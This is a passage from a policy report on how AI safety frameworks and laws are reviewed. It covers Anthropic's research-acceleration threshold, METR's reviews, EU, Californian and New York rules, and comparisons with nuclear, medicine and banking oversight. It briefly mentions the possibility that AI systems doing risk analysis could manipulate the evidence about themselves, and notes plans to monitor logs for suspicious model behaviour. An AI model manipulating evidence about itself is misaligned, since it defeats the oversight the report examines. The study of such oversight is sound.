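Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to identify the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate. If other factors keep slowing progress, AI's contribution may only keep the pace steady, and there could be a strong argument that the trend will continue rather than accelerate. The company adds that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

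This is a good reason if the danger is speed, but automated research has other dangers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, it warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude accelerates its work. If AI does most of a laboratory's work, people could lose sight of what happens there even if the laboratory advances at its usual pace. The July threshold would not apply to such a laboratory until models could replace its entire research staff.

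### The August report and its reviewers

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, describes the company's models as of 15 July, one week after the new threshold took effect. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its rating for automated research was also "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it than before because its best tests no longer distinguished between models. The blog describes this rating as unchanged, although METR's review in May reported the February rating as "very low".

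The most concrete discovery came from the look-back, which found that bioweapon filters had been missing from contractors' exchanges with the models for eleven months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on bioweapons as a result. Having to compare its safeguards with its earlier description of them gives a company some reason to look for such gaps. Anthropic published this one, although the first Risk Report had missed it.

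The August report also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. This review may catch errors that people overlook, but it is weak evidence that Claude itself can be trusted. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and that people should then consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

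METR reviewed two parts of the August report. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. It was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or vetoed its publication, a power the policy does not give it in a compulsory review. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report.

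#### A factor of 1.97

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The public version of the August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. That version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but also wrote that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

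With a ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 means growth of about 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough for that difference to matter. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it made a borderline result look clear. However, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

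METR wrote the review as part of a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on the study, examining the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

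The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of 2 therefore depended heavily on the method. METR also based its conclusion on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers can see that an outsider with good access believes the acceleration is real, but they cannot check its main reasons.

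### The threshold is met in November

Anthropic published its next finding in its share prospectus instead of a Risk Report. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

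Anthropic based the decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers both expected and observed doublings. Including expected doublings makes the threshold stricter. Benchmark results describe past research, so a company that waited for them would always decide late. But outsiders can check forecasts less easily than test results, and Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

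A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall rate of progress. But they leave it unclear whether the next Risk Report must have an outside review. The general rule applies when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has named no such model. However, a separate list of what the company will do once it meets the threshold includes Risk Reports "subject to external review", which suggests that the review is now due anyway.

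In the same list, Anthropic commits to ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, and better internal testing of its safeguards. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. None of these measures requires Anthropic to slow down. It would have to delay its models only in narrower cases, for instance if it could not make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained and it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a similarly capable model.

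METR's study came out five days before the announcement and may have contributed to it. The finding came outside the regular reporting cycle. The August report had put the acceleration below the threshold, and the next report is not due until February 2027. One advantage of a prospectus over a voluntary report is that a company can be liable for misleading investors in it.

### Does reviewing a policy weaken it?

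The critics' best evidence is the timing of the February rewrite. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic admitted how hard it had become to rule out that a model had crossed the lower research threshold. Fourteen days later, it abolished that threshold and kept a version of the higher one. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 replaced this requirement with a recommendation to the whole industry, though a Risk Report may contain some of the same analysis.

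Critics of the rewrite argue that a promise is worth little if the company can change it when it is time to keep it. Some had understood the old policy as a firm commitment to stop if models reached a dangerous level of ability, and say that people made career decisions because of it. They expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the commitment to stop. These critics see the July revision as part of a pattern in which the definition becomes harder to meet as models approach it. The normalisation of deviance at NASA followed a similar course, although Anthropic publishes each new version with a comparison to the last.

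Defenders of the rewrite answer that nobody had managed this kind of risk before, so the first policy was bound to need more than small corrections. Williams and Freund also note that the old promise was always conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published their analysis on its website, but the views are their own. They wrote it before the April and July revisions, so it does not assess them. At first they disliked Version 3.0, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. After studying it they became more positive, concluding that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. They value the Risk Reports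 because these cover internal models and explain the company's decisions, which no other frontier developer does in a structured way. They still worry that Anthropic is "effectively grading its own homework" and that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The November announcement counts partly in Anthropic's favour, because the company declared its threshold met even though it had narrowed the definition four months earlier. The case that the July text excludes has not arisen either, since METR found that progress was speeding up. Some thought Anthropic should have acted sooner. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who compared the study with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

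But the rewrite also removed most of what Anthropic would have to do after declaring that a threshold had been crossed. The company therefore has less reason to hide a crossing. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether investors, governments or the public respond to the news, because the policy itself requires little.

The July revision also reduced internal scrutiny a little. Anthropic used to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular security clearance, but now it only has to share it with at least 200 people. The others get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

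Reviewers could guard against a shifting definition by applying the old and new wording to the same models for at least one report. Readers would then know that any difference in the results came from the definition. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish changes to the text, but not to work out what the old text would have implied.

### What the Code of Practice requires

A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must also review its own framework, on a schedule it cannot change by itself. Measure 1.3 requires the company to assess the framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market. The company must do this sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. Such grounds could include a serious incident or a major change in how the company develops its models.

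In the assessment, the company first considers whether the framework suits the risks of its models, given how people use them now and will probably use them over the next 12 months. It then lists each time it failed to follow the framework, explains why, and plans corrections. The assessment covers more than Anthropic's annual compliance review, which deals only with procedure, but the company conducts it itself, whereas Anthropic hires a third party.

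The Code does not set the thresholds, and a signatory can still revise its own. Each new version of the framework needs a changelog that explains how and why the company changed it, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must also remain at least state of the art. This gives the AI Office some basis for objecting if a company weakens its framework.

Measure 7.6 sets a shorter interval for Model Reports. A signatory must give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. The first exception matters most for gradual delegation, because a company can skip the six-monthly update for an unchanged model even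 if ten times as many people come to depend on it. The company then has to update the report only when its safety case no longer holds.

Signatories must reconsider their frameworks every year, but the AI Act sets no deadline for revising the Code itself. Article 56 requires the Commission and the AI Board to monitor regularly whether the Code meets its objectives. It also requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate revision of the Code "as appropriate", particularly when new technical standards emerge.

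### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

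The law does not prescribe how to carry out the annual review. A company can weaken its framework as long as it explains why, which makes the change visible to the state and the public. Anthropic already discloses changes to its framework voluntarily in roughly the same way.

The duty may not even apply to Anthropic's best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and contains the disputed research threshold. Williams and Freund point out that the company has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Anthropic could therefore probably revise the threshold without giving California a justification, unless the change also affected the compliance framework.

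SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders have to rely on what companies publish themselves, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports.

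New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow the Californian law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It includes the annual framework review and the summaries on internal use. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers and publish annual reports.

| Review | Interval | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
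| Anthropic's Risk Report | 3 to 6 months | The public, with redactions |
| Framework assessment under the Code | 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds | The AI Office, if the framework changes |
| Model Report under the Code | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The AI Office |
| Framework review under SB 53 | 1 year | The public, if there is a material change |
| Internal-use summary under SB 53 | 3 months by default | California's Office of Emergency Services |
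| Definitions in SB 53 | 1 year, starting by 1 January 2027 | The California Legislature |

The last review in the table is the only one that a government carries out. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must consider new evidence and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change these definitions. In making its recommendations, the department must take into account whether a developer can tell in advance if a definition will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this.

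The first review can address an obvious problem with the definition of a frontier model. If the state counts compute as Anthropic does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside that definition, even though some were among the most capable in the world. The department could recommend a lower compute threshold, a different measure of capability, or a definition that relies more on the developer's size.

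## What periodic review has caught and missed in other fields

Most built-in reviews of AI have taken place once or not at all, so it is too early to judge them. Governments have reviewed ordinary laws, nuclear plants, medicines and banks for much longer, and the reviews in each field have a different weakness that AI reviews could share.

### EU review clauses

Article 112 of the AI Act is one of many review clauses that the Commission must carry out, and several studies show how well it does so. The European Court of Auditors sampled 133 reviews from 2013 to 2016 by the Commission's departments for the environment, industry, home affairs and health. Of the 85 reviews it checked for punctuality, 69 were late. The average delay was just over a year, and just over 16 months for the most thorough kinds of review. Late reports from the member states explain some of the delay, but the Commission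 rarely told Parliament and the Council why a review was late. Its first review of the AI Act was more than nine months late, which is fairly typical.

Many laws are never evaluated. *Closing the regulatory cycle?* (Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, 2016) used 216 evaluations from 2000 to 2012 to examine how many EU laws the European Commission had evaluated and how well. By the end of 2012, the Commission had evaluated only a third of the major laws adopted between 2000 and 2002 (van Voorst, 2015, *Ex-post evaluation by the European Commission*). A 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Ex post legislative evaluations in the European Commission*, extends the period to 2004 and reports that 58 per cent of major laws had no evaluation.

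These figures are the best argument for review clauses. Mastenbroek and colleagues found that the Commission evaluates laws mostly when it is legally required to. It has some reason to avoid evaluations, since they can lead to changes it doesn't want. But legislators may add review clauses to the laws they care about most, which would get more attention anyway, so the clauses are probably only part of the reason these laws are evaluated.

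The quality of the evaluations is mixed. According to van Voorst, only 52 per cent of those in the 2016 study covered a law's effects on society. The rest dealt with procedure, such as whether governments had put the law into force. Just 29 per cent gave enough information for others to repeat the work. The dissertation gives the reports an average of 5.6 on a nine-point scale and finds that outside consultants did significantly better than the Commission's own staff.

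Evaluators also struggle when nobody recorded conditions before the law. For example, the EU's directive on environmental noise had no impact assessment. According to the European Court of Auditors, its evaluators had to use the first noise maps made under the directive as their baseline, so they could measure only the changes that came after those maps.

#### What happens after a review

The auditors found that 79 of 88 completed reviews set out clear results or next steps, but Parliament reacted within six months to only 17 of 77 reports, and the Council to 27. Van Voorst cites another study, which found that Parliament used 34 of 220 evaluations to pressure the Commission, mainly where the law was already controversial.

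Reviews feed into new laws. The Commission's work programme for 2017 contained 32 legislative initiatives, and 27 of them built on an earlier review. This shows that a typical proposal has a review behind it, but not how many reviews led to nothing.

*The (non-)use of ex post legislative evaluations by the European Commission* looks at why some reviews have no effect. The researchers picked three good evaluations from a set of 313, so that poor quality could not explain the outcome, then compared documents and conducted 19 interviews. The Commission proposed everything the evaluators had recommended on the rules for seeds, and most of what they had recommended on cooperation between consumer protection authorities. After the animal welfare evaluation, it proposed no legislation, although the evaluators had recommended some.

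The researchers expected opposition from Parliament, the Council or interest groups to explain the difference, but the Commission sometimes followed recommendations that powerful groups opposed. Low political priority combined with a general wish to legislate less was enough to stop it from acting. Because the study covers only three cases from one department, it can help explain how this happens but can't establish how often.

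AI is a high priority for the Commission, which should help, but the wish to legislate less is also strong. *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, says the Commission published eight packages to simplify EU law in 2025, including one on digital rules, all without an impact assessment. It adds that the Commission hesitates to follow up even good evaluations if that would reopen a law that was hard to negotiate, as the AI Act certainly was.

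#### The warning before Dieselgate

Car emissions are the clearest case of a review that found an important problem and changed nothing. In November 2013, the European Commission acknowledged in a review of the rules for approving new cars that the official tests might not represent real driving. Cars could therefore pollute more on the road than the limits allowed. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission's impact assessment for a new vehicle emissions law, published two months later, took no account of this problem. In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during tests.

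The reviewers had noticed the more general problem that the official measurement no longer described what was happening on the road, though they had not discovered the fraud. A review of AI could run into the same problem if models did well in tests but people used them in ways the tests did not cover.

This is the closest comparison with AI because the same institution carries out the reviews under the same kind of clause. But a delay matters more with AI. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a review that arrives a year late describes models with about a ninth of the effective compute of the newest ones.

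### Ten-year reviews of nuclear plants

Nuclear plants run for decades, and their operators keep modifying them. Engineers check each modification when they make it, but someone also has to check the combined effect, because changes that are safe individually can add up to a problem. Suppose a plant's emergency generator can supply 5,000 kilowatts and the safety equipment needs 4,400. Over ten years, engineers add eight devices that need 90 kilowatts each. Each device takes less than 2 per cent of the generator's capacity, but together they bring the demand to 5,120 kilowatts, more than the generator can supply.

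The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for the nuclear industry, recommends a periodic safety review. Its 2013 guide is *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-25), and it has since circulated a draft successor, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*. The operator carries out the review about every ten years, after agreeing with the regulator on the scope and the standards to apply. The whole process should take no more than three years.

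The draft divides the review into 14 safety factors. Some concern the equipment, such as its design, condition and ageing. Others cover accident analysis, hazards such as floods, the plant's safety record, its organisation and safety culture, human factors, emergency planning and the radiation the plant releases. The operator then combines the results in a global assessment, because a weakness in one area can make a weakness in another more dangerous.

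Reviewers compare the plant with its own licence and safety documents to see whether it still matches what the regulator approved. They also compare it with current standards to see whether the approved design is still good enough. A plant can pass either comparison and fail the other.

The IAEA gives ten reasons for choosing a ten-year interval. They include the combined effect of plant modifications and changes in staff numbers and experience, management, how the operator runs the plant, and the nearby population. The IAEA warns that with a much longer interval, the people who did the last review may have left, taking their knowledge with them. It also accepts that a country can use continuous safety programmes instead of periodic reviews, as long as they achieve the same objectives.

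#### Fessenheim and Fukushima

In France, the comparison with current standards led to a safety upgrade at an old reactor. French reactors have no fixed closing date, but each needs a full review every ten years to keep running. In July 2011, after the third review of reactor 1 at Fessenheim, then the country's oldest, the French nuclear safety authority allowed up to ten more years of operation, subject to conditions. One condition required the operator, EDF, to strengthen the concrete base under the reactor by mid-2013 so that molten fuel would take longer to break through in a severe accident, and EDF did the work.

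Expectations had risen in the more than thirty years since the reactor started up, but the base had not worn out, so a review that used only the original licence could have passed it. It is harder to find a clear public case in which a ten-year review caught many small modifications that had together become dangerous. The reasoning behind that part of the review is convincing, but the evidence for it is thinner.

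A review can also miss a danger that lies outside its scope. In February 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator approved another ten years of operation for reactor 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, which was about to turn 40. The decision followed a review of ageing equipment, which was narrower than the IAEA recommends and did not cover tsunamis. The equipment may well have been fit for another decade, but a month after the approval, a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant could withstand knocked out the reactor's cooling, and the reactor melted down. The operator, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but had commissioned further study instead of building defences.

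Much of nuclear periodic review is hard to apply to AI. A nuclear plant is a single site with a single operator, and only a few hundred are operating worldwide. Reviewers can also compare a plant with detailed standards, whereas there is no agreed standard for how many decisions a bank or ministry should leave to people. A ten-year interval makes sense for a reactor that runs for 40 years or more, but a first nuclear review can take three years, and few AI models stay in use that long. The use of two baselines transfers more easily, because a reviewer could compare an organisation's use of AI both with what the organisation originally approved and with what experts now consider safe.

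### Periodic safety reports for medicines

Companies test a new medicine on relatively few patients for a limited time before selling it, so side effects that are rare or take years to appear often emerge only afterwards. The EU therefore requires companies to send regulators periodic safety update reports, by default every six months for the first two years on the market, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that.

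Reports are due most often when regulators know least about the medicine, and less often as experience accumulates. Each report must cover the medicine's benefits as well as its risks. It must also include sales figures and an estimate of how many people have taken the medicine, because 50 cases of liver damage indicate a much higher risk among a thousand patients than among ten million. If several companies sell medicines with the same active substance, EU regulators can assess their reports together. After an assessment, regulators can keep a medicine's authorisation as it is, change it, suspend it or revoke it.

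*The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management of biopharmaceuticals* (Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2012) analysed 70 reports on biopharmaceuticals, which are medicines made with living cells. Companies submitted the reports in the EU between July 2008 and June 2010, and 57 of them contained potential safety concerns. A potential concern gives regulators a reason to investigate, but it may turn out to be harmless or something they already know about.

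Sources other than periodic review seem to matter more for urgent action. Regulators use the word "signal" for a possible new link between a medicine and a harm. Signals can come from many places, including spontaneous reports, in which doctors or patients notify the authorities of a suspected side effect (*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*). *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* covers almost a hundred alerts over seven years, which were most often based on spontaneous reports. The alerts usually led to a change in the medicine's official product information, and about one in ten led to the medicine's withdrawal from the market.

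This comparison somewhat understates the value of periodic reports. Agencies issue alerts for urgent problems, which usually surface before the next scheduled report. Periodic reports may be more useful for minor changes that never need an alert. The two sources also overlap, since companies include the spontaneous reports they know of in their periodic ones. Still, a regulator that relied only on scheduled reports would probably learn of many serious dangers too late.

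#### Harms that look ordinary

Both kinds of report are poor at detecting side effects that are common conditions even without the medicine. Suppose a million people take a medicine for a year, and it causes 20 cases of a liver disease that would normally affect one of them. Doctors will find this strange and report it. If the medicine instead raises the number of heart attacks from 5,000 to 6,000, it harms fifty times as many people, but each doctor sees only a few heart attacks, in patients old enough for them to be unsurprising, and has little reason to suspect the medicine.

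Something similar happened with the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in September 2004 after five years on sale, by which time tens of millions of people had taken it. Earlier research had raised concerns about heart attacks and strokes, but settling the question required a comparison with similar people who had not taken the drug. That comparison came from a clinical trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Patients taking it had more heart attacks and strokes than those taking a placebo, and the difference became clear after 18 months.

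Harm from gradual delegation would probably look more like the heart attacks than the liver disease. Rejected job applications and badly argued official letters are common with or without software. Reviewers would learn little from counting them without a comparison group, which becomes harder to find as more organisations adopt AI.

Medicines are also easier to study than AI models in other ways. The active substance stays the same for decades, so evidence from 2015 still applies in 2025, while an AI company can change its model every few months. A pharmaceutical company knows roughly how much of its product it has sold. An AI company may know how many people use its model, but that number doesn't show whether they are checking their spelling or deciding who gets a loan.

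### Banking supervision before and after 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked banks one at a time. They made each bank hold capital (money from its owners that can absorb losses) in proportion to its risks. They assumed that if every bank was sound, the system would be too, but a bank can protect itself in ways that harm the others.

Suppose each bank in a country has 100 million euros of assets and 5 million of capital, and the rules require capital of at least 4 per cent of assets. If prices fall and each bank loses 2 million, it has 3 million of capital against 98 million of assets, or about 3.1 per cent. To comply again, it can sell 23 million of assets and use the money to repay its debts, which leaves 75 million of assets and brings its capital back to 4 per cent.

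One bank doing this hardly affects the market, but if all the banks do it at once, they push prices down further. A 1 per cent fall in the value of the remaining 75 million costs each bank another 0.75 million. Its capital falls to 2.25 million, which supports only 56.25 million of assets, so each bank must sell another 18 million. Every bank is following rules that help make the crisis worse. A supervisor who examined any one of these banks beforehand would have found that it met its requirements.

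Such checks gave false reassurance about the British bank Northern Rock. In the summer of 2007, the Financial Services Authority approved the bank's method of calculating its risks. The bank seemed to have more capital than it needed and planned to pay a higher dividend. But it raised most of its money from other financial institutions, and it lost that funding in August, when lenders everywhere became nervous at the same time. By September, customers were queuing to withdraw their savings.

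This was partly an ordinary failure of supervision. The authority had put Northern Rock on its longest review cycle, three years between full assessments, and later admitted that it had supervised the bank badly. A stricter supervisor might have objected to the bank's heavy reliance on one kind of funding. But even a strict supervisor looking at a single bank could not easily have known how many other banks would need to borrow from the same lenders in the same month.

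#### Watching the whole system

After the crisis, governments added macroprudential surveillance, which monitors the financial system as a whole. The EU's European Systemic Risk Board started work in 2011, and Britain set up the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England. These bodies look for weaknesses that many institutions share, such as rapid growth in household debt, and study how trouble at one institution could spread to others. They often compare current data with a long-run trend, so they can notice a slow build-up that looks normal from one year to the next.

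The Bank of England had already been doing such surveillance through the regular financial stability reports it had published since 1996. Some of them had pointed out weaknesses that mattered in 2008, but the Bank lacked a way to act on its concerns. The new bodies therefore got tools as well as information, though some got far stronger tools than others.

The European Systemic Risk Board can issue warnings and recommendations, but it cannot force a government to act. In November 2016, it warned eight countries about risks from house prices and mortgage debt that its surveillance had identified. In September 2019, it concluded that six of the eight had still not done enough, although several had taken some measures. It sent the six formal recommendations, which require a country to act or explain why it won't.

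Britain's committee has more influence over the regulators who set rules for lenders. In June 2014, it was concerned that more people were taking out mortgages that were very large relative to their incomes. It recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income make up no more than 15 per cent of a lender's new mortgages, and the regulators had the limit in place by October. The committee was responding to the rising share of these loans across the whole market, not to any single loan, and it acted before anything had gone wrong.

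The same committee was less successful with pension funds. In 2018 it examined the risk from funds that used derivatives to increase their exposure to government bonds, and saw a need for closer monitoring. Many of these investments were run through funds based in other countries, under other regulators. When bond prices fell sharply in September 2022, pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further, as in the example of the banks. The Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds to stop the spiral.

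Of the four fields, banking has the most in common with gradual delegation, because a danger can build up while every organisation follows the rules. But financial supervisors have a common unit, money, and banks must already report their debts and assets in a standard form. Supervisors can study centuries of financial crises to learn which trends, such as rising household debt, tend to come before one. Gradual delegation has no such record and no obvious equivalent warning sign. Regulators can also make banks hold more capital without judging individual loans. It is less obvious what a regulator would require of thousands of employers who had each handed over a reasonable number of decisions.

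### The features that went with success

The five questions about a review's design help to explain why some of these reviews achieved more than others.

| Review | Trigger | Unit of assessment | Main evidence | Baseline | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU laws | A date in the law | One law | Official data, studies and consultations | Often missing | Usually only a report |
| Nuclear plants | About every ten years | One plant | The operator's inspections and analyses | The licence and current standards | A plan for improvements, and in France a decision on whether the reactor can continue |
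| Medicines | Six months to three years | One active substance | Side effects, studies and sales | What regulators already know about the medicine | A decision to keep, change, suspend or revoke the authorisation |
| The financial system | Continuous | The whole system | Standard reports from institutions, and market data | Long-run trends | Anything from a warning to a binding limit |

Reviews had the most effect when an organisation's permission to continue operating or selling a product depended on the result. EDF strengthened the reactor base at Fessenheim so that it could keep running the reactor, and a pharmaceutical company has to cooperate with a review to keep selling its product. A review of a law lacks this leverage. Reviewers also did better when someone outside the organisation had a say in the baseline, as nuclear regulators do when they agree the review's standards in advance.

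Regular reviews worked best alongside a faster source of information. Spontaneous reports revealed dangers that could not wait for the next periodic safety report. The IAEA regards the ten-year review as an addition to routine checks.

These conclusions come from a handful of cases, and successes are hard to count because nobody sees the accidents that reviews prevented. In all three failures, somebody had examined the relevant risk beforehand, but nobody with the power to act had been obliged to do enough about it. The Commission knew in 2013 that emissions tests might be unrealistic, TEPCO had calculated the height of a possible tsunami three years before the disaster, and the Bank of England had studied the pension funds' derivatives four years before it had to step in. Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time.

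## Whether the existing provisions can detect gradual delegation

A slow rise in delegation to AI might not produce any warning signs. A hypothetical case can help show whether anyone would have to look for them.

### A ten-year case

Suppose that in January 2029, software makes 10 per cent of all welfare, credit and hiring decisions in the EU without anyone looking at the individual case before the decision takes effect. A person may still supervise the software and hear appeals. The share rises by six percentage points a year, passes half in 2035 and reaches 70 per cent at the end of 2038.

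In this case, hundreds of systems from many companies contribute to the rise in delegation. Each system meets its legal duties and none causes a serious incident. For years at a time, no important new model appears, and organisations adopt software they could have bought earlier. The case is at least legally possible. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, but allows them if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

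The table assumes that every provision stays as it is in December 2026, and that Parliament and the Council let the Commission's delegated powers renew.

| Provision | Does it start? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual review of the AI Act's lists | Ten times | No change, because all three uses are already on the high-risk list |
| Evaluation of area headings, transparency and supervision | 2032 and 2036 | No need for a new area |
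| Evaluation of the whole Act | 2029, 2033 and 2037 | Could discuss the rise, but need not |
| Assessment of enforcement | 2031 | Companies are complying |
| Post-market monitoring | Continuously | Each system performs as documented |
| Incident reporting | No | Nothing to report |
| Re-tests after an increase in compute | Only for new or retrained models | No information about the models already in use |
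| Re-tests at time intervals | Yes, if a company has chosen an interval | Much the same scores as last time |
| Framework assessment under the Code of Practice | Ten times per company | Considers the use of that company's models |
| Model Report update because of changed use | If the company thinks its safety case no longer holds | Covers one company's models at most |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | 20 to 40 times | Covers catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models |
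| Framework reviews in California and New York | Ten times per large developer | Covers that developer's own framework |
| California's review of its definitions | Ten times | Considers which developers the law should cover |

The Commission alone would complete sixteen fixed-date reviews in ten years, and the companies would complete many more. But none of these reviews would require anyone to calculate the 70 per cent figure. Most reviews that depend on an event would never start, because the rise involves no event that would trigger them.

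### The argument in five premises

The table suggests an argument that the existing provisions would miss gradual delegation:

1. They assess one system, model or developer at a time.
2. Delegation is a property of the whole, such as a labour market or a welfare state.
3. They admit mainly incidents and capability tests as evidence.
4. None of them fixes a baseline for human involvement.
5. None of them obliges anyone to act on a finding about the total.

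Premise 5 concerns what happens after someone notices the rise. If it were false, the rest of the argument could still be right, in which case the rise would go unnoticed. For each premise, the Act, the Code or Anthropic's policy contains some text that counts against it, but these texts differ a lot in scope.

### Extent of use and dependence

Premise 1 is mostly true. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers and deployers will assess the risks of their own systems, while the Commission will assess risks when it updates Annex III. The Commission's assessment is an exception to the premise because each Annex III entry describes a use, such as screening job applicants, and covers every product sold for that use.

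When the Commission decides whether to add a use, Article 7(2) requires it to consider the extent of use, how autonomously the system acts, and whether a human can override it. The Commission must also consider how far the people affected depend on the outcome, particularly if they cannot reasonably opt out.

Dependence can grow even if no system changes. Suppose someone applies to five employers chosen at random. If 10 per cent of employers leave hiring decisions to software, the chance that software decides all five applications is about one in 100,000 (0.1^5). If 70 per cent do, the chance is about one in six (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). A Commission official could cite this increase under Article 7(2) as evidence that people can no longer avoid automated decisions.

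The Article 7 criteria are used to decide whether a use belongs on the high-risk list, and welfare, credit and hiring are already on it. The annual review would therefore have the same result in 2038 as in 2029. The only stricter category is prohibition, which Article 7 does not cover.

The criteria could matter more for uses not yet on the list. In its first annual review, the European Commission promised to monitor how intensively companies use AI in debt collection, and growing use could help justify adding it to the list. Providers of debt-collection software would then have the same duties that providers of hiring software already meet in the ten-year case, but these duties do not limit how many organisations buy a system.

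### Risks to society as a whole

The Act's definition of systemic risk is the best answer to premise 2. Under Article 3(65), which the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* reprints, a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
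- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers.

The ten-year case has the last two features, at least if the rise does some harm. Software that makes most credit and hiring decisions clearly affects the market. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the market condition outdated, because damage to democratic debate or social relations may not show up in market figures. That criticism matters more for welfare offices than for banks and employers.

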